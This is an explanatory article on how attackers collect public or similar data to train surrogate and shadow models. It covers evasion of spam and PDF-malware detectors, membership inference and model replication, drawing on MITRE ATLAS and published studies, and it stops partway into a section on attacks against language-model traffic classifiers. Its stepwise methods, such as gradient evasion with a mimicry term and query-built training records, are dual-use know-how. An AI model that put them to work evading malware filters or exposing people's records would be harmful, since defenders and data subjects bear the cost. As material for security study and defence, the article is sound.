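# Using public datasets that resemble a victim's training data to stage attacks on machine learning systems

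## What does it mean to attack a model with data like its training data?

An email provider trains a spam filter on messages its users have marked as spam or legitimate. It keeps those messages private and runs the filter on its own servers, so a spammer can see neither. But similar emails are easy to find. Anyone can save the spam in their own inbox, and researchers have published archives of both spam and ordinary email. A spammer who gathers enough of both can train a separate filter and rewrite messages until that filter lets them through. If the two filters are alike enough, the provider's filter will let them through as well.

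In this example, the provider's filter is the target model, and the labelled messages are its training set. The training set is a finite sample from the training distribution, which is the whole mix of senders, languages, scams and newsletters that the messages came from. The same distribution could just as well have produced a different training set.

The spammer's collection is an auxiliary dataset, meaning data that the attacker holds and that resembles the target's training data, whether or not the two share any messages. It may differ systematically from the training data, for instance because its spam is ten years old. Statisticians call this a distribution shift.

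The home-made filter is a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target. The attacker can look inside it, so they can work out exactly how each change of wording moves its spam score. An input that the attacker prepares on the surrogate transfers if it also works on the target. The attacker can use a shadow model for membership inference, an attack that decides whether a given example, such as one person's email, was in the target's training set. They train the shadow model on known examples, compare its outputs on those examples (members) with its outputs on others (non-members), and then look for the same difference in the target's outputs.

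Query access is the ability to send inputs to the target and see its outputs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, counts only the queries that an attacker can make before sending the final malicious input. It also separates attackers by how much detail they get in each answer, which may be a bare label, scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for every class. Some attackers get no answer at all. A malware author may have no way to query the detector on a victim's network, whereas a spammer can usually open an account with the email provider and send mail to it.

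### Where the data comes into an attack

The spammer's first move has a standard name in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as a living knowledge base that draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack systems in order to test them. It is based on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks on computer systems. Both catalogues sort attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at a given stage, and then by technique and sub-technique, which describe how the attacker pursues that goal.

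The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) includes a sub-technique called "Datasets" (AML.T0002.000), in which adversaries "may collect public datasets to use in their operations." According to the entry, datasets may be valuable to them if the victim organisation uses them or if they are "representative of the data used by the victim organization". Attackers can use either kind to stage attacks and tailor them to the victim. The definition gives no measure of how representative the data has to be, and much of the research on these attacks is an attempt to find out.

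"Datasets" is part of a broader technique, Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which also covers public models and configuration files. *mitre atlas attack pattern*, a copy of the catalogue hosted by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), lists it under the tactic Resource Development, in which attackers make, buy or steal what they will need later.

The attacker begins with Reconnaissance, finding out what the victim uses from sources such as research papers and blog posts by the victim's own staff. MITRE observes that organisations often take an open-source model architecture and train it on additional proprietary data, so a spammer who learns which architecture the provider chose can build a more realistic imitation. Next the attacker acquires data and builds a proxy model, ATLAS's term for a surrogate. The attacker can train the proxy on representative data, train it on inputs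 labelled with the target's own answers, or use an existing pre-trained model.

The attack now enters the stage that ATLAS calls AI Attack Staging. With full access to the proxy, the attacker searches for inputs that fool it, expecting them to fool a sufficiently similar target too. ATLAS lists this as Black-Box Transfer. The attacker sends nothing to the real system until this search is done.

Most of this work can happen on the attacker's own hardware. A provider can defend its filter against probing by limiting the number of queries, charging for them, or watching for accounts that send hundreds of nearly identical messages. Those measures have no effect while the spammer tests messages against a private copy, and the first message that reaches the provider may be one that gets past the filter. MITRE calls some staging techniques "difficult to mitigate" because the attacker can perform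 them offline.

The attacker does leave some traces. Some datasets require registration, and a victim that hosts a dataset on its own servers learns something about who downloaded it. A careful attacker may also want to test the finished input on the target before relying on it, although MITRE notes that a few queries can be enough.

How much an attacker with similar data still needs to interact with the target model depends on the aim. Evasion can work without any preparatory queries. Copying a model by replication requires querying it repeatedly and training the copy on its answers, and membership inference requires some information about how the target handles the record in question. In both of these attacks, similar data lets the attacker do part of the work offline, but the rest still involves the target and could be detected.

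ATLAS lists acquiring data separately from planting it. MITRE's earlier entry, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, covers attackers who tamper with training data and release it publicly, where a victim might pick it up. The July 2026 release has a broader entry for poisoned datasets, models and agent tools. Poisoning changes the target model, and it succeeds only if the victim trains on the bad data. Downloading data doesn't change the target model or require a mistake by its owner. An attacker may do both, using similar data to design the poison. But even if the provider in the opening example vetted every training message perfectly, the spammer could still use a home-made filter against it.

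### The victim's data, the same source, or a different source

ATLAS's phrase "representative of the data" covers very different situations. The best case for an attacker is to have the victim's actual training data, or part of it. This doesn't require theft if the provider trained its filter on a public spam archive, because the spammer can download the same archive. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) notes that the attacker may gain information about the victim's system, legally or illegally, or that both sides may rely on the same state-of-the-art resources.

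An attacker may instead have different examples from the same source. Suppose the spammer keeps accounts with the provider and saves every message they receive. None of these messages has to be in the training set, but they come from the same senders and campaigns as the training messages. The spammer's collection would closely match the training data, though a few accounts are not a random sample of the provider's users.

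The data may instead come from a different source and share only the task with the victim's training data, as with an old archive from a university mail server. The emails are still labelled "spam" or "legitimate", but the scams, the newsletters and the labellers' habits are different.

Alecci and colleagues tested this last situation on three simple image tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). For each task, they collected one dataset through Bing and another through Google. After removing duplicates and checking the images by hand, they kept 10,000 from each source, with equal numbers in the two classes. They cleaned both datasets the same way, so the remaining differences came mostly from the search engines. They then trained surrogates and targets on matching and mismatching combinations of data source, model architecture and class balance (the proportion of examples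 in each class). Across the whole experiment, mismatches in these three factors caused what they call a "non-negligible loss of attack performance".

If researchers train the surrogate and the target on the same images, their success rate applies to an attacker who has the victim's data. It may be far too high for an attacker who has only an old archive from elsewhere. The distinction between having the training data and having similar data is even more basic in membership inference, because an attacker who knows that a file is the complete training set already knows which records the model was trained on.

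Alecci and colleagues call it unrealistic that the attacker and victim share a dataset in most earlier experiments. They ran into the problem when they tried to test large technology companies' models through the official interfaces, because they needed data to train a surrogate and knew nothing about the victim's data. They also point out that a real attacker does not know beforehand which situation applies. The spammer can measure how well a message fools the home-made filter, but cannot tell from that alone how closely that filter agrees with the victim's.

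### Formal descriptions of what an attacker knows

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) gave an early formal description in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their classifier computes a score *g*(*x*) for an input *x* and treats the input as legitimate if the score is below zero and as malicious otherwise. It learned from a training set *D* sampled from a distribution *p*(*X*, *Y*) over inputs and labels. The attacker starts with a malicious input and tries to lower its score as much as possible while staying within a maximum distance, *d*max, of the original. For spam, the distance could be the number of words the attacker changes, since changing too many would lose the spammer's intended message.

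Biggio and colleagues consider attackers with two levels of knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the feature space (the measurable properties into which the system converts each email), the type of classifier and the trained model itself. This attacker can compute the model's score, *g*(*x*), directly and doesn't need an auxiliary dataset. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the feature space and the type of classifier, but has neither the trained model nor its training data, *D*. This attacker collects a surrogate dataset, *D*′, trains a classifier on it, and minimises that classifier's score, *ĝ*(*x*), instead of the real one. If the target answers queries, the attacker can use its outputs to label *D*′. These labels are better than the true ones because the attacker wants to reproduce the target's decisions, including its errors.

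This attacker knows more than "limited" suggests, because Biggio and colleagues assume that *D*′ comes from the same distribution as *D*. The ways they mention to obtain it include intercepting network traffic while the classifier is running and collecting spam and legitimate email "from an alternate source". Intercepted traffic plausibly satisfies the assumption, but email from another source may well not, and Alecci and colleagues would count it as a mismatch.

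Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, noticed that researchers used the word "black-box" inconsistently. For example, one black-box attacker knew every feature the model used, while another had only the raw data. To describe attackers in more detail, they proposed the FAIL model, which has four dimensions. Features are the properties of an input that the attacker knows about. Algorithms refers to the learning method the attacker uses, which may or may not be the victim's. Instances are the labelled examples the attacker has, and leverage is the set of features the attacker can change.

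The auxiliary dataset belongs under "instances," the category in which Suciu and colleagues ask whether the attacker knows all or only part of the training set, and whether the known examples are enough to train a robust classifier. An attacker at the weak end of the scale has none of the original examples and trains on an independent collection.

A poor collection can mislead the attacker. Suppose the spammer's archive contains almost no invoices. A scam in the form of an invoice may then easily get past the surrogate, which was trained on so few. The provider's filter has processed thousands of invoices and catches the scam. The spammer has mistaken a gap in the surrogate for a weakness in the target, and so overestimates the attack.

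The other three dimensions limit what an attacker can achieve with good data. In an example from Suciu and colleagues, a commercial malware detector may combine a publicly known architecture and known features, such as a program's system calls, with secret features, such as reputation scores. A spam filter could similarly use the sending server's reputation as a secret feature. A spammer with a perfect copy of the training emails would still not know how the provider calculates that reputation. Rewriting the message would not improve it either, and features that an attacker cannot change can cancel the effect of changes to the others.

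Suya and colleagues grade the data itself, by quantity and by quality. For quantity they ask whether there is enough to train a useful model. For quality they ask how far the auxiliary and training data overlap in their inputs and labels, with three grades: none, partial and complete. They measure overlap between distributions and not between individual files, so the victim's own data and fresh data from the same source both count as complete overlap. The schemes therefore draw their lines in different places:

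| What the attacker holds | Biggio and colleagues | Suciu and colleagues | Suya and colleagues | Alecci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own training data | More than limited knowledge | Instances: all or part of the training set | Complete overlap | Same source |
| Other data from the same source | Limited knowledge | Instances: independent collection | Complete overlap | Same source |
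| Data from a different source for the same task | Outside the formal assumption | Instances: independent collection | Typically partial overlap | Different source |

The bottom row is probably the most common in practice. Suya and colleagues argue that attackers can usually get large amounts of somewhat similar data from the internet but probably can't sample from a private training distribution. Yet none of the 164 attacks they surveyed assumed plenty of auxiliary data with only partial or no overlap. Later work has begun to test such mismatches in particular applications. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the scheme of Alecci and colleagues to systems that detect manipulated media, assuming that real attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution.

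## Where does the attacker's dataset come from?

Before collecting data, an attacker has to work out what the victim's data probably looks like, and the task is the first clue. If most of an email provider's customers live in Brazil, for instance, most of its training messages will be in Portuguese.

The victim may also have described its data in public. Commercial laboratories publish many papers at leading machine learning conferences, and MITRE notes that these often give enough detail for others to reproduce an approach. Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, give a more current picture of a company's work. Company blogs tend to be more practical and may mention the software behind a system or how customers use it. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) points to the manuals that providers publish for users of their cloud models. Documentation for a model or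 dataset may name the data sources, and some laws now require developers to publish a summary of their training data.

In a 2020 exercise listed in MITRE's catalogue, the AI research team at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, attacked the company's own detector of malware traffic. The team built a model based on a published paper about recognising malicious web addresses, trained it on a dataset similar to the detector's, and got similar performance. As employees, they were in a position to know that the datasets were similar, while an outsider with the same paper would have had to guess.

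An attacker can learn more about the training data from the target's answers. By sending varied pictures to a photo classifier, for example, they can build a list of its classes, such as "oak tree" and "bicycle". Confidence scores reveal more than labels alone. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which introduced shadow models, found that its target could not confidently recognise classes with few training examples. Persistently low scores for a class may therefore mean that it was rare in the training data. But outsiders seldom learn exactly how the victim cleaned its data, which years it covers or how many examples each class has.

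The table lists the main sources of data, roughly from the closest match to the most remote.

| Source | Access the attacker needs | Main cost | What usually differs from the victim's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public corpus the victim used | A download, sometimes with registration | Storage and time | Which files the victim kept and how it cleaned them |
| A fresh sample from the same source | The source itself, such as public web pages | Scraping and cleaning | Time period and filtering rules |
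| Data scraped to match a class list | The class names and a search engine | Scraping and checking labels | Labels, style and class balance |
| Data from a related domain | A download | Very little | Nearly everything, including the classes |
| Records built from statistics | Summary figures for each feature | Very little | Relationships between features |
| Records built by querying the target | Queries that return scores | Often millions of queries | Rare classes |
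| Output of a generator fitted to the victim's data | The generator, or data published from it | Computing for many shadow generators | The generator's errors |

### The same corpus

The usual example of a target trained on public data is PDFrate, which classifies PDF files as malicious or harmless. Researchers commonly describe it as trained on files from Contagio, a public archive of malware. If so, anyone can obtain files used to train it. However, an attacker cannot tell from the archive alone which files the developers selected or how PDFrate turns a file into features, so the attacker's copy could still classify some PDFs differently from the original.

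In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) used Contagio as a source of malware to disguise. Their attacker knows nothing about PDFrate's training set and sees only whether PDFrate accepts or rejects a file. They took 500 malicious PDFs from the archive and altered them step by step, looking for versions that PDFrate would accept and that were still malicious. They used these files because an earlier study had, which made the results comparable. An attacker needs some malware to get past a detector, and a public archive supplies it even to one who never trains a surrogate.

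### A fresh sample from the same source

Researchers usually create the attacker's dataset by splitting one dataset in two. Shokri and colleagues took 67,330 hospital stays from files the Texas health department had made public. They trained the target model on 10,000 of them and drew the shadow models' data from the rest. The attacker's records therefore came from the same hospitals and years as the victim's and followed the same coding rules. A real attacker has to go back to the source and repeat the victim's data collection as closely as possible.

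Two students did this for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI described in 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news and spam, so it held back the full model and released a smaller version with a technical description. It also withheld the training corpus, WebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for a later reconstruction called OpenWebText2, lists the processing steps known from OpenAI's description. OpenAI removed duplicate addresses and Wikipedia pages, then applied "heuristic based cleaning" without disclosing the rules.

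In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience of language modelling, rebuilt the corpus. The students started from an existing archive of Reddit posts and extracted the links with more than three upvotes. They dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text, and they removed Wikipedia because many tests of language models draw on it. After extracting the text of each page, they kept only what a language-identification program recognised as English. They then compared documents by their sequences of five tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed those that were too similar. Finally, they discarded documents shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be incoherent.

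They released the result as OpenWebText. The UCI Machine Learning Repository gives its size as 8,013,769 documents, or 38 gigabytes of text.

The students then trained their own version of the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, by adapting the code of another language model. They estimated the cloud computing cost at about $50,000, but Google donated theirs. That figure covers only the training, though people sometimes quote it as the price of the whole project. Gokaslan and colleagues give no separate cost for the dataset, which mainly required downloading and filtering many web pages. An attacker who wants similar data for a smaller surrogate could spend far less than $50,000.

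The copy achieved "similar perplexities over most datasets" to the original, where perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. So the published description was enough to train a comparably capable model. The similar perplexities are weaker evidence that the two corpora match, because models trained on different pages can predict text equally well overall.

The corpora differed in at least one respect. OpenAI later released 260,000 WebText documents, too late for the students to use when designing their cleaning rules. All were between 40 and 1,024 units long in GPT-2's encoding, whereas OpenWebText has a higher minimum, counted in different units, and no maximum. The students could not tell whether their other filters matched OpenAI's, and their attempts to contact GPT-2's developers failed. An attacker in their position could use even a small official sample to check the reconstruction.

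OpenWebText and WebText probably share many pages, since both consist of pages from popular Reddit links. This overlap helps an attacker build a surrogate, but it complicates membership inference because the attacker cannot assume that a page in OpenWebText was either present in or absent from WebText.

MITRE lists the replication as an exercise and concludes that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have copied GPT-2 before the security community was prepared. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that Facebook used OpenWebText to train its language model RoBERTa. The dataset was also the most downloaded of the 20,000 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, from February into April 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February alone. An attacker who targets a model trained on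 OpenWebText can download that part of the training data instead of reconstructing it.

A larger reconstruction of a training set does not always resemble the original more closely. OpenWebText2 covers Reddit submissions up to April 2020 and contains 17,103,059 documents, more than twice as many as OpenWebText. But pages written in 2020 cannot have been in the training data of a model OpenAI finished in 2019. An attacker who knows the target's age would do better to remove them.

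Sources can also disappear. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_openwebtext2* marks that copy of OpenWebText2 as defunct because the source data is no longer available. People can no longer download it from that page, but those who already have copies can still use them.

### Scraped data and borrowed datasets

An attacker who does not know where the victim's data came from can start from the names of the classes. *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested this with CIFAR-100, a standard research collection of small colour images in 100 classes. The researchers collected about 550 images per class from Naver, a South Korean search portal, then cropped each image to its centre and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the originals. In their tests, membership inference worked about as well with these images as with real CIFAR-100 images.

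CIFAR-100, however, is easy to imitate. Every class has 600 images, so an attacker who collects equal numbers matches its balance by chance. A bank's fraud detector may have learned from one fraudulent payment for every thousand honest ones, and an attacker could not infer that ratio from the labels "fraud" and "not fraud". The classes in CIFAR-100 are also easy to search for. A search engine will not return 550 scans of a rare disease, and the images it does return do not come with a reliable diagnosis. Any mistakes in the search results become wrong labels in the attacker's dataset. Checking the images by hand, as Alecci and colleagues did, takes time and sometimes expertise.

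Data from a related domain is easier to get but less similar to the victim's training data. He and colleagues also attacked models trained on CIFAR-100 using Place80, a set of 60,000 photographs of scenes in 80 categories. A model trained on scenes cannot directly stand in for one that recognises objects, because their labels do not correspond. It can still serve as a shadow model if the attack ignores what the classes mean, as theirs did by using only a model's three highest scores for an image. Models tend to assign higher confidence to examples they were trained on, whatever those examples show, so the attacker may be able to learn this pattern from scenes and apply it to objects.

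Labelling the borrowed images with the target model's outputs would take at least one query per image and would not make the images any more like the victim's training data.

### Records built from statistics or from the target's answers

Sometimes the attacker has no suitable examples. Shokri and colleagues tested two ways to attack a model without them, using a dataset of shopping histories. Each record showed whether a customer had bought each of 600 products, and the target model sorted customers into 100 shopping styles. The researchers had trained the target on 10,000 records using Google's cloud service, without knowing what kind of model the service built.

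Their simpler method uses only summary statistics. The attacker needs to know what share of customers bought each product, and then generates imaginary customers by using that share as the probability of buying each product, independently of the others. This requires no queries to the target, but it loses the correlations between products. If 3% of real customers buy nappies and 2% buy baby wipes, many of them are the same people, but only about 0.06% of the generated customers will have bought both.

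Their other method extracts the data from the target itself. It relies on the idea that records the target classifies confidently should resemble its training records. The attacker picks a class and sends the target a random record, then changes up to 128 of the 600 features at random and sends the new version, keeping it if the target's score for the chosen class has not fallen. After ten rejected changes in a row, the attacker halves the number of features to change, down to a minimum of four, to make the search finer.

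The search can stop once the chosen class has the highest score and that score is above 0.2. Even then, the attacker accepts the record only with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise keeps searching. The finished records had an average score of only 0.24, but this is far above the 0.01 that each class would get if 100 classes were scored equally.

Shokri and colleagues trained shadow models on each kind of data and used them for membership inference. They measured precision (the share of records identified as members that were members) and recall (the share of members that the attack found). Half the tested records were members, so random guessing would give a precision of 0.5.

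| Data for the shadow models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Real records from the same dataset | 0.935 | 0.994 |
| Records built from statistics | 0.795 | 0.991 |
| Records built by querying the target | 0.896 | 0.526 |

With the queried records, the attack wrongly labeled few records as members but missed almost half the actual members. Shokri and colleagues report 90% accuracy, but that figure is the attack's precision. If the figures pool all the classes, the attack classified only about 73% of records correctly. The comparison with the statistical method is also slightly uneven, because that method used 187,300 generated records and 20 shadow models, while the attack with queried data used 30,000 records and eight shadow models.

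The search also failed for rare classes. Precision fell below 0.1 for a few classes, each making up less than 0.6% of the target's training data. The target was trained on too few examples of these classes to predict them with confidence, so the search had little information to guide it.

Each synthetic record took 156 queries on average, so 30,000 records took nearly 4.7 million queries. That many would run into the limits, charges and monitoring that offline work avoids. The method also needs scores, because a label alone does not show whether a small change was an improvement. Shokri and colleagues warn that it may not work for high-resolution images, because there are too many possible inputs to search. *Synthetic is all you need* (Guépin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have shown it to be effective only for records made up of yes-or-no features.

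### Data from a generative model

Guépin and colleagues studied a case where the victim supplies the substitute data. A hospital or bank that cannot share its records may fit a statistical model, called a generator, to them and publish artificial records drawn from it. The attacker wants to know whether a particular person's record was in the original data. The standard attack on such a release requires an auxiliary dataset of real records from the same distribution, and Guépin and colleagues argue that attackers often can't realistically get one for medical or financial data. Such records are specific to a place, a disease or a type of customer, and close equivalents are rarely public.

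In the standard attack, the attacker draws many small datasets from the auxiliary data and adds the target person's record to half of them. They fit a shadow generator to each dataset and use it to produce synthetic data. They then train a classifier to detect whether a synthetic dataset came from a generator trained on the person's record. Guépin and colleagues kept this procedure but drew the small datasets from synthetic records instead.

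They tested two attackers, both of whom know which method the victim used to fit its generator. The stronger one can request unlimited records from the generator. The weaker one has only the published dataset, which contains as many records as the original, and fits a second generator to it to produce more.

The experiments used census data from the UK and the US, two types of generator and private datasets of 1,000 records. With real auxiliary data, the attack was correct about 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The attacker who could query the generator reached 65.5%, and the one with only the published data reached 62.8%. A different way of analysing the synthetic data gave slightly lower figures, 63.3% and 60.2%. Without real auxiliary data, the attacker therefore lost much, but not all, of the advantage over guessing.

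These are averages for ten people in each dataset whom Guépin and colleagues chose because their records were unusual and therefore easier to detect. An ordinary person's risk is likely to be lower. Attacking several releases also takes more computing with synthetic data, because the attacker has to train new shadow generators and a new classifier for each release. With real auxiliary data, the attacker can reuse the same ones for every release of the same kind.

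Synthetic data has a further disadvantage over real auxiliary data. If the person was in the original dataset, their record has already influenced the attacker's synthetic records. Both halves of the attacker's small datasets then carry a trace of the person, so the classifier has trouble learning what their presence changes. Guépin and colleagues call this double counting. To estimate its effect, they gave the attacker synthetic data from a generator that had never seen the person, and accuracy rose to 85.8%, higher than with real auxiliary data. No real attacker could do this, since the victim would have to fit a second generator without that person. An attacker might instead delete the synthetic records closest to the person's own, but Guépin and colleagues had not tested this and expected it might bias the data.

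The result also matters for privacy law. The test under the EU's data protection regulation is whether someone could identify a person by "means reasonably likely to be used". An organisation can plausibly argue that no outsider has a second set of patient records like its own, but it cannot argue that outsiders lack a synthetic dataset it has published. Guépin and colleagues expected similar trends for generators with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output, but did not test them.

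When the victim has published no synthetic data, an attacker could ask a general-purpose language model to write, say, a thousand fake bank emails, which requires no access to the target. But the emails would reflect what the language model had learned about bank emails, and the attacker would have no direct way to tell how closely they resembled the ones in the victim's training set.

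## How does similar data help an attacker evade a classifier?

Once an attacker has trained a surrogate on similar data, evasion becomes a search for a slightly changed input that the surrogate scores as harmless. Biggio and colleagues write this search as an optimisation problem, with *x*₀ for the original input, *ĝ* for the surrogate's score and *d*max for the largest permitted change:

minimise *ĝ*(*x*) subject to *d*(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ *d*max,

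The surrogate accepts any message that scores below zero, but Biggio and colleagues have the attacker push the score as low as the limit allows, because a provider could catch a message that only just passes by moving its threshold a little. A wide margin also helps because the surrogate's boundary between spam and legitimate email never exactly matches the target's.

The attacker finds the low-scoring version using the surrogate's gradient, which lists how fast the score rises as each feature increases. They take a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recompute the gradient and step again. If a step goes past *d*max, they move the input back to the edge of the permitted region. They stop when another step would barely lower the score.

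The search can fail if it reaches regions where the attacker has no data. A spam filter will score an email made of 400 semicolons, but its training does not constrain that score, so the surrogate and the target may differ completely. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term to the attacker's objective, which becomes *ĝ*(*x*) − *λp̂*(*x*). Here *p̂*(*x*) estimates how densely the attacker's own legitimate examples cluster around *x*, and *λ* sets the term's weight. The extra term, which they call mimicry, pulls the search towards inputs that resemble real legitimate ones, though the attacker usually has to change the input more. The attacker thus uses the auxiliary dataset both to train the surrogate and to judge where its scores can be trusted.

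### A worked example with two features

Suppose a provider's filter uses only two features of an email, the number of times the word "winner" appears (*x*₁) and the number of exclamation marks (*x*₂). Its score is 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ minus a constant, so its weights are (2, 1). The spammer's message scores 3 and has to get below zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, we allow fractional counts and measure the size of a change as a straight-line distance.

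For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights. A spammer who knew the weights would remove two "winners" for every exclamation mark removed. Each unit of change in that direction lowers the message's score by √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, so the score reaches zero after 1.34 units.

The spammer doesn't know the provider's weights, so they train a surrogate, which has weights (1, 1). They then cut both features equally, by about 0.71 each per unit of change. The provider's score falls by 2 × 0.71 + 0.71, or about 2.12 per unit. Although the surrogate's weights are wrong, this is 95% of the best possible reduction, and the message needs 1.41 units of change instead of 1.34.

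Now suppose the spammer had trained on the archive of a university sports club, where "winner" appears mostly in match reports. The surrogate learns to treat the word as a sign of legitimate email and ends up with weights (−1, 2). The spammer adds about 0.45 "winners" and removes about 0.89 exclamation marks per unit of change, which lowers the surrogate's score by 2.24. On the provider's filter, the two changes cancel exactly (2 × 0.45 − 0.89 = 0, allowing for rounding), so the real score stays the same however far the spammer goes in this direction.

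The 95% and the zero are cosines of the angles between the two models' gradients, a measure called gradient alignment. For weights **w** and **ŵ** it equals (**w** · **ŵ**) / (|**w**| |**ŵ**|). A value of 1 means that the surrogate gives the attacker the ideal direction. If the value is negative, following the surrogate makes the message look more like spam. This would happen with a surrogate whose weights are (−1, 1), which has an alignment of about −0.32. In most real classifiers, the gradient changes from one input to the next, so the same two models may be well aligned for one email and badly aligned for another.

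*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) explains transfer partly by alignment. It highlights two main factors, the first of which is how vulnerable the target itself is. Suppose another filter also gave the spammer's message a score of 3 but had weights of (0.2, 0.1). The surrogate with weights (1, 1) would be just as well aligned with this filter, but the spammer would have to change the message by about 14 units, which is probably more than they could manage without losing the sales pitch.

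The second factor Demontis and colleagues identify is the complexity of the surrogate. A very flexible model can fit chance patterns in a small dataset, such as one talkative sender who never uses exclamation marks, and its gradient will then partly reflect those patterns. They tested their account on a wide range of linear and non-linear classifiers and report that it holds for both evasion and poisoning.

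### How little data is enough?

Biggio and colleagues tried their method on detectors of malicious PDF files. They took 500 malicious files from Contagio and 500 harmless ones from the web, and described each file by how often it contained each of about 100 keywords from the PDF format. Removing parts of a PDF tends to break it, so their attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 per file. They randomly split the 1,000 files in half, trained the target on one half, and trained each surrogate on 100 files from the other. They used five such splits, with five surrogates for each.

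This attacker had query access and used the target's labels for the surrogate's 100 files. Using the true labels instead gave similar results, because the targets classified almost all of these files correctly.

Biggio and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, then counted how many altered malicious files it missed. The easiest target was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the examples on either side. An attacker with full access could evade it almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file, and one with only a surrogate dataset of 100 files did slightly worse.

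Without the mimicry term, neural networks were much harder to evade. Their scores were nearly flat for most malicious files, so the search had no gradient to follow and stopped after a few steps. Adding the term provided a gradient and made the networks much easier to evade, with or without full access. Against the linear detector, the same term hindered the attack by making the search take a less direct path.

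A fifth as much data as the target had was enough here, but the task was easy and the attacker's 100 files came from the same pool as the target's. The experiment therefore tests how much data an attacker needs when the quality of that data is close to ideal.

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online detector of malicious PDFs that someone else had built. They took 100 malicious PDFs at random from a dataset known to PDFrate and altered them without breaking their malicious behavior. PDFrate estimates how likely a file is to be malicious from the votes of 1,000 decision trees. It uses 202 features, 135 of which its developers had described in a report. The attacker could freely change about a sixth of the features and could increase the values of another sixth.

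Šrndić and Laskov compared attackers by whether they knew the features, the training data and the learning algorithm. The least informed attacker, who knew only the features, could copy the characteristics of a file that PDFrate accepted, or collect malicious and harmless files and train a surrogate on them. These attacks lowered PDFrate's median score from almost 100% to about 33%. An attacker who also had the training data and knew the type of classifier lowered it to about 28%.

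Knowing both the training data and the algorithm thus lowered the median score by only about five percentage points. That is surprisingly little, given how much Šrndić and Laskov emphasise the quality of the surrogate data. But some files did worse than the median, and whether a score of 33% gets a file through depends on the alarm threshold the user sets. PDFrate's developers had proposed retraining the detector on examples of the attack they expected. When Šrndić and Laskov tried this defence on attacks that differed from the expected one, detection accuracy fell below 10%.

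All these attackers knew which features the classifier used. Šrndić and Laskov left out attackers without this knowledge because they knew of no technique such attackers could use. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2021 survey by Li, Li and colleagues, concludes that knowing the defender's features is critical to transfer attacks on malware detectors. Each developer of a malware detector chooses which properties of a file to measure, whereas photographs all come as pixels.

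An attacker with very few examples can get more training data by querying the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot and colleagues start with a small seed set, have the target label it, and train a first surrogate on those labels. They then shift the seed inputs in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest and have the target label the new inputs too. Several rounds of this produce a much larger dataset, chosen to show where the target's label changes. But each round sends more inputs to the target, which gives up some of the secrecy of working offline.

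Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, also remove the need for queries. Their attacker has only a few images of the kind the target classifies. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, instead relax the requirement for resemblance, using one kind of image to prepare attacks on another.

### A test on an industrial malware detector

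In 2021, Kaspersky, a security company, tested how well surrogates worked against a much larger detector. It built a neural network similar to the one in its product and trained it on about 300 million files, half harmless and half malicious. The network detected about 60% of the malware in a test collection when set to raise a false alarm on only one harmless file in 100,000.

Kaspersky first attacked the network with full access to it, using the gradient method from Papernot and colleagues' work. About 89% of the malicious files that the network had previously caught got past it after the attack.

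Next, the company took the role of an attacker who can't see the network but has the customer's copy of the software. Many security products compute a file's features on the customer's machine and send only those to the vendor's servers, so an attacker can take the software apart to learn how it computes them. The attacker can also scan any file to see the verdict.

Kaspersky collected a large set of malicious and harmless files that were not in the network's training data. It labelled them once with the verdicts of the network alone and once with those of the full product, then trained surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers. Attacks prepared on these surrogates worked about as well against the original network as attacks prepared with full access to it, and sometimes better, though the search took more steps.

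An attacker could do better without seeing the target, because a gradient search can get stuck in a region where the target's score is flat, as Biggio and colleagues' search did on their neural networks. A surrogate's score may still slope in that region.

This is some of the best evidence that an attacker doesn't need the victim's own files. However, a security company collected both datasets, presumably from similar sources, and few attackers have that advantage. Kaspersky also points out that evading this one model would not get malware past its product, which combines several models with detection rules and human analysts.

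### Public benchmark data and no queries

In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) studied an attacker who downloads public data and never queries the target. The targets sort records of network traffic into normal activity and various kinds of attack. Seven are language models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, which receive each record as a short text description. Li compared them with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and with a small neural network.

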